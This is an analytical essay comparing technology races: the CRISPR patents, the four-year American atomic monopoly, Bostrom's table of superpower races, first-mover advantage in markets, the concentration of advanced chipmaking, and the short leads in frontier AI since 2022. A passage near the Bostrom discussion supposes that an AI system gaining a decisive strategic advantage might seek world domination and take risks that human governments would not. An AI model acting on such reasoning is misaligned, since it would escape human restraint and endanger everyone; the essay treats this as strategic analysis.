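Credit and patents for CRISPR went to different people because they were awarded for different steps. The Nobel committee honoured the women who had shown how to aim Cas9, while the patent board ruled for the first team to use it in eukaryotic cells. Bell got both the credit and the patent for the telephone. His patent covered the basic method and every later improvement that depended on it, so a rival with a better transmitter still needed his permission.

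The contested CRISPR patents are narrower, covering one protein in one class of cells, and scientists already had two other ways of editing genes when the race began. Zhang's group reported in 2015 that a different protein, Cas12a, could edit human cells, and Doudna and her colleagues have since found others. CRISPR also lacks the network effect that helped AT&T, because a protein works just as well in one laboratory when other laboratories use different ones. Frontier AI is closer to CRISPR in this respect, as Jason Furman's contrast between AI and social networks suggests.

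Base editing, which David Liu's laboratory at Harvard introduced in 2016, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Most base editors contain a modified Cas9, so they only partly avoid the Cas9 patents. Wu (2026) reports in *Beam sues 2 biotechs, alleging theft of base editing trade secrets* that Beam Therapeutics accuses a former scientist of taking confidential information and using it to start a rival treatment at another company, YolTech. Serapha Bio, which has licensed that treatment, denies the allegations.

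## The atomic bomb and the four-year American monopoly

Unlike the inventors of the telephone and CRISPR gene editing, who wanted credit and a market, the governments that looked into atomic bombs during the Second World War wanted power over their enemies. The United States tested the first bomb on July 16, 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet test of August 29, 1949. If being first with a very powerful weapon lets a country dominate its rivals, the effect should show in those four years.

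An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which split more atoms. Two materials were practical at the time, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and it is very hard to separate because its atoms weigh barely 1 percent less than the others. Plutonium forms inside a nuclear reactor, and chemists can then extract it from the radioactive fuel. Producing either material takes a lot of uranium and enormous factories. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts the cost of the American programme, the Manhattan Project, at about $2 billion. Only about $74 million of that went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

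### The race against Germany

Two chemists in Berlin published the discovery of fission in January 1939, and the German army set up a uranium programme that September. Refugee physicists, such as Leo Szilard in the United States and Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain, feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. In March 1940 Frisch and Peierls wrote a short memorandum explaining how a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235 would work. They seriously underestimated how much uranium it would need, but they got the essential physics right, and the British government set up a committee to pursue the idea.

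American fears of a German bomb peaked in the summer of 1942. In June Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory working on plutonium, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no intelligence about the German work and had assumed that the Germans were as clever as the Americans and had started earlier. Compton was also arguing for a faster American programme, which would benefit his own laboratory.

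Germany was giving up on a bomb at almost the same time. In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, its army received orders to stop any research that would not produce results in time for use in the war. According to PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb*, the army then asked its scientists for the first time when it could expect nuclear weapons. They answered that a bomb was possible in principle but would be very expensive and would not be ready soon. The army handed the project over to the Reich Research Council, which kept it at laboratory scale. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* dates the end of the idea of a German bomb to a meeting in June 1942, the month of Compton's warning, when the physicist Werner Heisenberg told the military he was sceptical.

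Albert Speer, the armaments minister, backed the V-2 rocket instead. Germany spent about 2 billion marks on the rocket and about 10 million on uranium research. It produced less than 14 tonnes of uranium metal during the war, while a single American pilot reactor contained 100 tonnes by the end of 1943. The Germans never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

Historians disagree about what the German scientists thought they were doing. Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, argues that they had a weapons programme and understood the task. Popp and colleagues reply that Germany never started a bomb programme, because nobody there produced anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. They think Germany might just have managed to build a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun a determined effort by mid-1940. Much of this dispute is about what counts as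 a bomb programme. Neither side believes that Germany attempted the industrial effort a bomb required, so from mid-1942 the Manhattan Project had no serious rival.

#### Carrying on without a rival

British intelligence reached roughly that conclusion by the end of 1943. It could follow Heisenberg's movements far too easily for him to be running a secret crash programme, and it saw no sign of the necessary factories. German physicists were also still publishing, and about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays appeared in German journals during the war. Peierls, who read them for the first few years, found the picture "reassuring".

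General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but that he could not treat the question as closed while any evidence pointed the other way. The Germans had uranium and had shown an early interest in fission, and their published papers might have been a trick. Before reaching Germany, the Allies would have found it almost impossible to prove that the Germans had no programme.

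In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy", but by June he was describing the race in the past tense. The project's workforce peaked at about 125,000 around the same time. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the chief scientist of a mission that followed the Allied armies, found papers in Strasbourg about Germany's atomic work. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes him as later calling them irrefutable evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos because his reason for being there had gone, and Wellerstein says he was the only scientist who did.

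Popp and colleagues think that by 1944 the project had become too large to stop. The United States was also still at war with Japan, so a weapon that scientists had wanted as a deterrent to Hitler became one for use against a country that had no bomb. The race with Germany explains why the United States started so early and spent so much, but not why the work continued in 1945.

### How many bombs the monopoly contained

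The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945 and built very few more over the next two years. The Department of Energy later declassified the size of the stockpile.

| Year | Bombs | Combined explosive power (kilotons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9,530 |

Some reference works give higher numbers. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 32 bombs for 1947 and 110 for 1948, probably from estimates that predate the official figures. The government released the official figures only in 1993, according to FAS's *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013).

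Even the smaller numbers exceed how many bombs the air force could have used in the early years. A bomb in the stockpile was largely a set of parts, and American Heritage's *Terrifying Peacekeeper* reports that the United States had no atomic bombs ready in 1947.

The factories could have supplied material for more bombs than the United States built. The three reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, each ran at 250 megawatts, and a reactor of that type makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day per megawatt. Together they could make about 560 grams a day, enough for about 33 bombs a year like the one dropped on Nagasaki. The United States added seven bombs in 1946 and four in 1947, as the wartime organisation ran down. It built most of the arsenal in the last two years of the monopoly.

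### How long officials thought it would last

American leaders expected their monopoly to last longer than it did. Groves predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years, and President Harry Truman thought it would "never" match the American achievement, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. Groves knew how much industry a bomb required and didn't believe Soviet industry could provide it.

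The professional forecasters came closer, but their estimates became less accurate over time. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces these estimates. In October 1946 the forecasters expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 they thought it doubtful that one would appear before 1953. By July 1948 they gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest that was "remotely possible", in the words of the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. They repeated these dates on August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet test. *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* (Burr) reports that they gave mid-1953 again after the test, three days before Truman announced it. The British forecast, which predicted a Soviet bomb in January 1951, was wrong by less than a year and a half.

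Many of these analysts were physicists and engineers who had worked for the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. They wrongly concluded from pre-war geological surveys that the Soviet Union would run short of uranium. Britain and the United States had bought up the richest ore they could find, some of it more than half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2 percent. But by 1946 the Soviet Union was already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

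The analysts had good evidence that the Soviet Union was not short of uranium. In early 1947 an agent at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium to the Soviet Union every month. The whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use on such a scale except in extracting uranium metal, and each month's shipments were enough to produce 60 tons of uranium. In a report that June, the analysts noted that the shipments pointed to two large reactors, but they rejected the idea because they trusted an estimate that Soviet uranium reserves were too small to supply them.

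#### Spies, and knowing that it works

The forecasters also based their timetable on the American project, although the Soviet Union had help that the Americans had not had. Spies supplied so much about the American design that the first Soviet bomb may have been very similar to the Nagasaki one, according to Lynceans, a science discussion group. The United States itself had published some technical information after the war. German specialists were making uranium metal at Elektrostal, near Moscow. They could help without knowing how to design a bomb, and Steury goes too far when he writes that Heisenberg had been on the verge of building one.

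The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which would mean that spying saved it roughly two or three years. Steury calls the advantage of knowing for certain that a bomb would work "incalculable", and nobody has a good way to measure it, but Germany's example gives some idea of its value. Germany turned away from a bomb in 1942 partly because its experts thought it extremely unlikely that anyone could build one during the war, whereas after Hiroshima every government knew it could be done.

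Even with all this help, the Soviet Union took four years to build a bomb after Stalin ordered an all-out effort in 1945. The Manhattan Project took three years from its formal start in August 1942, after about three years of smaller-scale research. The design work at Los Alamos, which the spies copied, accounted for less than 4 percent of the American project's cost. The Soviet Union still had to mine its own uranium and build its own reactors, which took most of the time.

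### Why the monopoly did not become domination

The United States could not have conquered the Soviet Union with its 1947 arsenal. Long-range missiles did not exist, and the plutonium bomb barely fit in the B-29, the largest American bomber of the war. These bombers would have had to fly from overseas bases and get past Soviet fighters. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not by itself make the country surrender.

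The Soviet Union had recently survived worse than the loss of a few cities. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) points out that in 1941 and 1942 it lost much of its territory, its army and most of its factories to Germany, and still recovered. The reader guesses that losing a few cities would only have prompted Stalin to take the rest of Europe. This is speculation, but it agrees with the Harmon committee on the main point. The Soviet army was itself a deterrent as long as American bombs could not stop it from marching west.

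The monopoly did not make the Soviet Union noticeably more compliant either. In 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded the western sectors of Berlin, even though the United States had about 50 atomic bombs and the Soviets had none. Fear of the bomb may have kept Stalin from going further, for instance by shooting down the aircraft that supplied the city. But it is hard to find any concessions that the bomb won in these years.

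The United States also offered to trade its monopoly for permanent international control. In 1946 it proposed that an international agency take control of uranium mining and nuclear technology, after which America would give up its bombs. The plan, presented by the financier Bernard Baruch, would have abolished the great powers' veto over punishing violators. Stalin could see that his allies would be outvoted every time. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called it a scheme to secure "a veiled monopoly for the United States", as quoted in American Scientist. Craig and Radchenko argue that Stalin was sure the Americans meant to use the bomb against him, and that he would do anything to get his own. If they are right, the monopoly gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to build a bomb.

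#### The case for preventive war

Some people thought the United States should act before the Soviet Union got the bomb. They argued that the Soviets would get it sooner or later, and that the two sides might then fight a war that destroyed them both. A war in the late 1940s would be terrible, but they thought it would kill fewer people, because only one side would have atomic weapons and those would be far weaker than the hydrogen bombs that were coming.

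Bertrand Russell, a left-wing philosopher who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, publicly argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if Stalin refused international control, and he was prepared to carry out the threat. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said that if others wanted to bomb the Russians at five o'clock, he would ask why not at one, though he may have been trying to impress the generals.

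Histories of nuclear deterrence usually begin when two countries can destroy each other. In *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), Quester asked what had deterred the United States before then. According to Blackwell's *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Quester's answer was that the character of a liberal democracy prevented it from starting a war of mass destruction in cold blood. Quester found few public advocates of preventive war, and he judged it "much less than the once-and-for-all solution" to nuclear weapons. Physicists everywhere would still have known that a bomb was possible, so the United States would have had to police the world's uranium indefinitely.

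Quester's answer depends heavily on the words "in cold blood", because the same democracy had burned Japanese cities in 1945, when it was already at war. It is also hard to credit restraint for the lack of an attack in years when a strike would probably have failed. The years just after the monopoly are better evidence of restraint. The United States had 299 bombs in 1950 and 841 in 1952, when the Soviet arsenal was still small, and it still did not attack. By that time, though, even a few Soviet bombs could have destroyed Western European cities.

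The bad forecasts probably mattered too, because officials who expected the monopoly to last until 1953 had no reason to decide anything in 1949. CIA analysts also advised that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West, which weakened the case for striking first.

The Soviet Union built its bomb four years after the United States and had a much smaller arsenal for many years, but it still got most of what it wanted from the bomb, which was to make an American attack too dangerous to consider. Being second made the bomb only slightly less useful for that purpose.

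### Bostrom's table of technology races

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how far ahead the leader in a strategically important technology usually is. The bomb is one of his six examples of races between the superpowers. Leads could be very long in the distant past (China kept the secret of silk for more than two thousand years), but the lags in these six races were much shorter.

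| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
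| Missile with separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

The figures for the fission bomb and the satellite hold up, but others depend on what counts as the same achievement. The table dates the Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1953 but gives a lag of 36 months. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* notes that the Soviet test of August 1953 came only nine months after the first American one. Bostrom counts 36 months to a 1955 test of what he considers the first "true" Soviet fusion bomb, because most of its power came from fusion. Using nine months instead would reduce the table's median lag from 20 months to six and a half.

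By contrast, the spaceflight figure understates the gap. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, and the American flight a month later did not reach orbit. John Glenn became the first American to do so in February 1962, ten months after Gagarin. For missiles, the definition determines even which country won. Bostrom counts from the first deployed system, which was American, but the Soviet Union had flown a missile over intercontinental range in August 1957, more than a year before the United States did. He admits that the gaps are often somewhat arbitrary.

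His conclusion is loose enough that these corrections don't change it. The second country typically followed within a few months to a few years, often because it could spy, read what the first had published, or see that the technology worked. A longer lead did not necessarily bring more power. The five-year American lead in separately aimed warheads was the longest in the table, but the Soviet Union could already destroy American cities with ordinary missiles. The first human spaceflight brought mostly prestige, which Gagarin would have won even if his lead had been a day instead of a month.

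Bostrom compares these lags with the time an AI system might take to go from human level to far beyond it. If the transition took days or weeks, the leading project would probably finish before the second had begun. If it took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. He uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination, and he thinks the United States may have had one, or been able to get one, until 1949 and for some time afterwards. Given the size of the stockpile, this is hard to believe for 1947 but more plausible for 1950, after the monopoly had ended.

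#### Where AI could differ

Bostrom thought mathematical discoveries might be a closer parallel to AI than the bomb, which needed mines and factories. British government codebreakers, for example, had found two of the central ideas of modern cryptography by the early 1970s and kept them secret, but academics found the same ideas independently in 1976 and 1978. AI's physical requirements have since turned out to be more like the bomb's than he expected, because training the best models takes data centres that cost billions of dollars.

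He also thought an AI project might leak less. The Manhattan Project employed many thousands of people who could reveal its secrets, and a few did. An AI system that did most of its own research would have no unhappy employees for a rival to hire or bribe. But Bostrom notes that the system itself might be especially easy to steal, since a thief could carry the software away on a portable drive.

A follower may also become unable to copy the leader if the gap between them grows too wide. Bostrom compares such a follower to a racing cyclist who drops so far back that the riders ahead no longer shelter him from the wind. The Soviet Union never fell that far behind, because its physicists understood what the spies brought them.

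The last difference Bostrom gives is restraint. Governments rarely risk everything, even when the odds are good, and the people inside them disagree, hesitate and have scruples. Bostrom sees no reason to assume that an AI system would be held back in these ways, so it might accept a risk of failure that Truman's government would not. Grace adds that even if the United States could have used its bombs to dominate the world, any small group of Americans would have found it hard to do so.

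## How often market pioneers stay ahead, and why advanced chipmaking narrowed to a few firms

The first company to sell a new product has a monopoly until another company starts selling one too. In the 1970s and early 1980s, business schools taught that the first company could expect to stay ahead, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. Most research at the time seemed to support this, but many of the companies it counted as pioneers turned out not to have been first.

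### Why being first might help

In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery traced a pioneer's advantages to three sources. The pioneer may lead in technology, because it holds a patent or has more practice making the product. It may secure something scarce, such as a raw material or a good location, before anyone else wants it. And its customers may find it expensive to switch to a rival, for instance because they have trained their staff to use the pioneer's product. Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects, which had helped AT&T.

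Followers have advantages too. They can copy technology the pioneer paid to develop and sell to customers the pioneer paid to win over. They can wait to see which design works and what people want. A new technology may let them bypass the pioneer's, and a pioneer that has invested heavily in old products may be slow to respond. Digital Equipment Corporation, for example, was a successful pioneer of the minicomputer but failed when personal computers arrived.

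Copying is often cheap and quick. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) cites research by Edwin Mansfield, who found that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65 percent of the pioneer's cost and duplicated 60 percent of them within four years. In a study of 46 major new products, the average time before a competitor entered the market fell from nearly 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

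### What happened to the pioneers

In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) studied how pioneers had fared by looking up what magazines and books reported when each market was new, which guards against hindsight. In the 1960s, for example, a financial magazine called Howard Johnson's, not McDonald's, the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains".

Golder and Tellis studied 50 product categories and had full data on 36, ranging from canned milk to video games. They identified each category's pioneer, meaning the first company to sell the product, and its early leader, meaning the company with the largest share when sales began to take off.

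| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

On average, the early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers, and the companies that led at the time of the study entered 20 years after the pioneers. In markets that began after the Second World War, the gaps were five and 11 years. Chux, for instance, sold disposable diapers 11 years before Pampers. The typical post-war pioneer led its market for only five years, often while sales were still small.

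Only four of the 36 pioneers still led. They were Crisco shortening, Coca-Cola, RCA in colour television, and Bell, which needed its patents and a settlement with Western Union to dominate the telephone business.

#### Why earlier surveys were wrong

Many earlier studies used a database called PIMS, in which companies described their own businesses. Pioneers in PIMS had an average market share of about 30 percent, three times what Golder and Tellis found, and almost half of them led their markets.

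PIMS left out companies that had failed. If ten companies each pioneer a market, and five go bankrupt while the other five each end up with a 20 percent market share, the average share is 10 percent. A survey of only the survivors would put it at 20 percent. When Golder and Tellis dropped the failed pioneers from their own data, the average share rose from 10 percent to 19 percent, which accounts for about half the difference between their average and the one from PIMS.

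The rest probably comes from companies that wrongly thought they were pioneers. In PIMS, 52 percent of businesses called themselves pioneers, including some that competed directly with each other. Researchers also misidentified pioneers. One study treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, although Trommer's Red Letter had come out 14 years earlier.

Believers in the advantage of being first also liked to cite a list of 25 brands that led their markets in 1923, 19 of which still led sixty years later. The list is good evidence that a company with a large share can keep it for decades, but Golder and Tellis traced the history of 12 of these markets and found that only one of the leaders, Crisco, had been first.

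#### How far to trust the result

How often pioneers stay ahead depends partly on what counts as a market. Golder and Tellis treated Xerox as a follower because 3M had been selling copying machines since 1950, nine years before Xerox entered. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered plain-paper copying. Golder and Tellis had already warned that if researchers define markets narrowly enough, they can call any leader a pioneer. Counting Xerox as a pioneer would raise the number of pioneers that still led from four to five out of 36, so it would take many such changes to alter the conclusion that few pioneers stay ahead.

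The sample wasn't random either, but its bias mostly favoured pioneers. Golder and Tellis took 12 categories from the list of long-lasting leaders and chose another seven because they had famous pioneers.

A bigger limitation is that they measured market share, not profit. A company that disappears after ten good years may still have made its owners rich. Lieberman and Montgomery report a 2003 study by William Boulding and Markus Christen, which found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. A pioneer can therefore make good money from a lead that doesn't last, as Celera did on a smaller scale with its subscriptions.

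Even the evidence most favourable to pioneers doesn't look like winner-take-all. In a 1986 study of surviving brands, the second company to enter a market had a share 71 percent as large as the pioneer's, and the third company's was 58 percent as large. Among money market funds, which are easy to copy, first movers averaged 29 percent of the market and second movers 19 percent. In medicine, where the first drug has an edge over later ones, Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998) found that innovative latecomers in two categories still grew faster than the pioneer.

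Pioneers do best where customers' needs and the technology change slowly, according to the management researchers Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla. A later study of European mobile phone companies supports this. The pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. Frontier AI changes far faster than phone networks did, so it should be a poor market for pioneers unless a lead in AI helps a company gain the next lead. Lieberman himself now thinks that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", though being first helps in some circumstances.

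### How advanced chipmaking narrowed

A market can end up with very few companies even if its pioneers fail. In advanced chipmaking, the number of companies fell from 25 to three in under twenty years.

Chipmakers improve their products in generations called nodes, each fitting more transistors into the same area than the last. Companies use node names such as 7nm (seven nanometres) differently, even though the names look like measurements. The Hoover Institution notes that Intel's 10nm node is roughly equivalent to the 7nm node of the Taiwanese company TSMC.

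*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) counts the companies with a factory that could make chips at the most advanced node. By 2014 to 2016, only Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries were left, and GlobalFoundries then announced it would not develop the next node.

In 2017 a new factory for the next node cost about $7 billion, and the cost of a leading-edge factory had risen by 11 percent a year for 25 years. The first two costs in the table are based on these figures. The last cost comes from ICLE, a law and economics think tank.

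| | Companies at the leading edge | Cost of a new factory |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–2003 | 25 | about $1.5 billion |
| 2014–2016 | 4 | about $5.7 billion |
| 2026 | 3 | $10 billion to $20 billion |

Costs rise partly because advanced chips take more steps to make. A factory builds a chip in layers and prints each layer's pattern by shining light through a stencil called a mask. BCG's *Navigating the Semiconductor Manufacturing Costs* estimates that each major node has needed 5 to 15 percent more mask layers than the one before. Over five nodes, that compounds to about 28 to 100 percent more layers. More layers require more machines and a larger building to hold them.

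#### Fixed costs

A chipmaker has to pay for a new factory and for developing a new process before it can sell any of the chips they produce. These costs are largely fixed, so they take up a smaller share of revenue at a company that sells more. Suppose *n* companies split a market's total revenue *R* equally, and each must spend *F* to keep up. Each company then spends a fraction *nF*/*R* of its revenue to do so.

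With the cost of developing the process included, *F* rose by about 13 percent a year, while the chip market grew by about 5 percent. If all 25 companies had stayed, the share of revenue that each spent on keeping up would have been about two and a half times as large by 2015. That share could hold steady only if the number of companies fell by about 7 percent a year, which would have left ten. The same arithmetic applies to any business in which the cost of keeping up rises faster than revenue, and AI training could become one.

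In fact only four companies were left. Rising fixed costs were probably a cause of the decline, and Thompson and Spanuth consider this very plausible, but this simple calculation explains only part of it. Companies didn't share the market equally, so the small ones would have run into trouble sooner. A company that fell behind also had worse chips and fewer customers, which made the next factory harder to afford.

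#### Learning from production

Factories make chips on slices of silicon called wafers, and a tiny flaw can ruin a chip. The share of chips that work is called the yield. If a wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds 100 chips, each working chip costs $125 at a yield of 80 percent and $200 at a yield of 50 percent. Engineers raise the yield by finding what causes the flaws, and they have more chances to do so in a factory that processes more wafers. The company with the most orders therefore tends to have lower costs, which help it win more orders.

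A company can use the profits from one early start to fund the next. Samsung entered successive generations of memory chips first, earned high profits before its rivals arrived, and reinvested them in the following generation. It has done much worse at making processors. SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries* reports that Samsung has had poor yields since its 7nm node.

A firm's experience keeps rivals out only if they can't get the same knowledge another way. Lieberman found that latecomers entered 39 chemical industries even though practice lowered costs a great deal, because knowledge of the processes had spread. Chipmaking knowledge spreads too. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, guests said that many of the best senior people at SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had come from TSMC. But one of the guests, Jon Y, said that chipmakers divide the work into closely guarded compartments, so hiring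 one engineer doesn't give a rival knowledge of the whole process.

#### Customers' trust

Companies such as Apple and Nvidia design chips but pay a foundry, which makes chips for other companies, to produce them. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains that designers work with a kit from the foundry and fit each chip to one of its manufacturing processes. They can't simply take the finished design to another foundry if the first one is late. In 2018 it cost about $80 million to get a specialised chip into production using the most advanced technology, compared with $30 million using older technology.

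A designer therefore has to choose a foundry well before anyone knows whether the foundry's next node will work on time, and its past record is the best guide. ICLE warns that a foundry can lose customers for years if it falls behind by a single node. During those years it has less revenue to pay for the next factory and fewer wafers to learn from.

According to EDACafe (2020), TSMC was the only company to have reached 7nm by 2019 among those that make chips solely for others. Its revenue per wafer had risen 13 percent since 2014, while revenue per wafer had fallen 2 to 19 percent at GlobalFoundries, UMC and SMIC, which had stopped at 12nm or 14nm.

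Those companies stayed in business because cars, appliances and power supplies still need older chips, but that market is much less profitable. The American Economic Liberties Project (2024), which campaigns against monopolies, contrasts "massive profits" in the most advanced chips with thin margins and price wars in older ones.

### ASML and its machines

The remaining chipmakers all depend on one supplier, the Dutch company ASML. To make chips at 5nm and below, a factory needs machines that print patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, according to the OECD, and only ASML makes them. EUV light has a much shorter wavelength than the light in older machines, so it can print finer lines. Each machine contains more than 100,000 components from hundreds of suppliers, according to You On AI's *The Semiconductor Chokepoint*, and the newest model costs over $400 million. SemiAnalysis estimates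 that ASML also has more than 95 percent of the wider market for machines that print chip patterns.

ASML's monopoly is probably the most complete in the industry, but being early didn't guarantee success in its business. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of several generations of lithography machines, the kind ASML makes. Companies that moved first to a new generation failed when other companies weren't ready to supply the masks and light-sensitive coatings it needed.

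ASML sells to all three leading chipmakers, so its monopoly doesn't favour one of them over the others, but it does give governments power. CSET's *AI Chips* (2020) argued that the United States and its allies could use export controls to restrict other countries' access to advanced chips, because they controlled most of the factories and equipment. The United States has since cut the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC, forcing it to rely on a separate supply chain. The research group Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of AI chips in 2025 at roughly 6 percent. Having so few suppliers has given governments more leverage over rivals than the bomb gave the United States in the late 1940s.

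### How Intel lost its lead

Rising costs did not keep Intel ahead in chipmaking, even though it had the largest share of the market and spent $183 billion on research and new factories over about a decade. SemiAnalysis estimates that Intel was once three years ahead.

Intel lost this lead at its 10nm node. SemiAnalysis gives several reasons, including Intel's failure to adopt EUV. SemiWiki's *Leading Edge Logic Landscape 2018* still rated Intel's 10nm process slightly denser than its rivals' first 7nm processes, but forecast that the rivals' improved versions would overtake Intel in 2019 and stay ahead. TSMC led at the following nodes and now makes some of Intel's most advanced chips.

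Intel and TSMC could both buy the new technology. Intel's experience fits the pattern Lieberman and Montgomery described in 1988, in which a change in technology gives a follower an opening and the leader responds too slowly. High costs kept new companies out, but they couldn't protect Intel from a competitor already large enough to pay them.

### The market in 2026

Thompson and Spanuth calculated in 2021 that, if trends continued, the market could support only one leading-edge manufacturer by sometime between 2026 and 2032. They meant this as a sign that the trends couldn't continue. Costs have kept rising. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at 5nm and costs $28 to $30 billion at 2nm. But demand for AI chips has made revenue grow much faster than 5 percent a year. The ten largest foundries took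 in nearly $53.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 11.5 percent more than in the first, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026).

Three companies are therefore still competing at the leading edge, but one of them, TSMC, gets most of the business. It had 72.5 percent of foundry revenue in the second quarter, compared with 5.9 percent for Samsung and 5.4 percent for SMIC (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung's foundry business, in second place, earned about 8 percent as much as TSMC. By comparison, scientists who lose a race to solve a protein structure get 79 percent as many citations as the winner.

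That figure somewhat overstates TSMC's dominance, because foundry revenue excludes the processors Intel makes for itself and Samsung's large memory business. Still, among the races here in which several competitors are still trying, advanced chipmaking comes closest to winner-take-all, and TSMC, which now gets most of the foundry revenue, is not the company that used to lead.

TSMC could lose its lead in the same way. Chipmakers are changing the transistor's design and how power reaches it, and SemiAnalysis thinks TSMC's future dominance "is not guaranteed". These changes also make much of the existing equipment obsolete, so all three companies must buy new machines. TSMC has started well. Its 2nm node, which uses the new transistors, brought in its first revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *TrendForce：二季度全球前十大晶圆代工厂合计产值接近534.9亿美元 再创新高* (2026).

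Samsung and Intel remain behind TSMC, according to Lapedus in *Foundryecosystem Report*. But TSMC can't meet all the demand. In early 2026, a shortage of its 3nm capacity limited the supply of Apple's iPhone 17. Customers who can't get enough chips from TSMC have a good reason to help a second supplier catch up.

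## Frontier AI since 2022 and how long leads have lasted

In frontier AI, the longest clear lead since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 lasted about a year, and recent ones have lasted two to four months. By comparison, TSMC has led advanced chipmaking since about 2019.

Leads in AI are harder to date than the discovery of DNA's structure, because no single result ends the contest. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are scored sets of questions or tasks. A model can do well on one benchmark and badly on another, so two organisations each combine many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, scores 150. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, launched a similar Progress Index in October.

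In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the Progress Index to measure how long open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. Three of the lags in the table are his, and the other two come from Epoch AI's data.

| Advance | Released | A rival that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 14, 2023 | A Chinese model, May 2024 | 14 months |
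| First reasoning models (OpenAI) | September 12, 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 20, 2025 | 130 days |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 17, 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), March 31, 2025 | 104 days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 23, 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), July 27, 2026 | 95 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 1, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI), November 4, 2026 | 64 days |

GPT-4's 14-month lead over Chinese models was the widest gap between the United States and China that Epoch AI found between 2023 and the end of 2025. An American rival had clearly passed GPT-4 by June 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 to GPT-4's 126.

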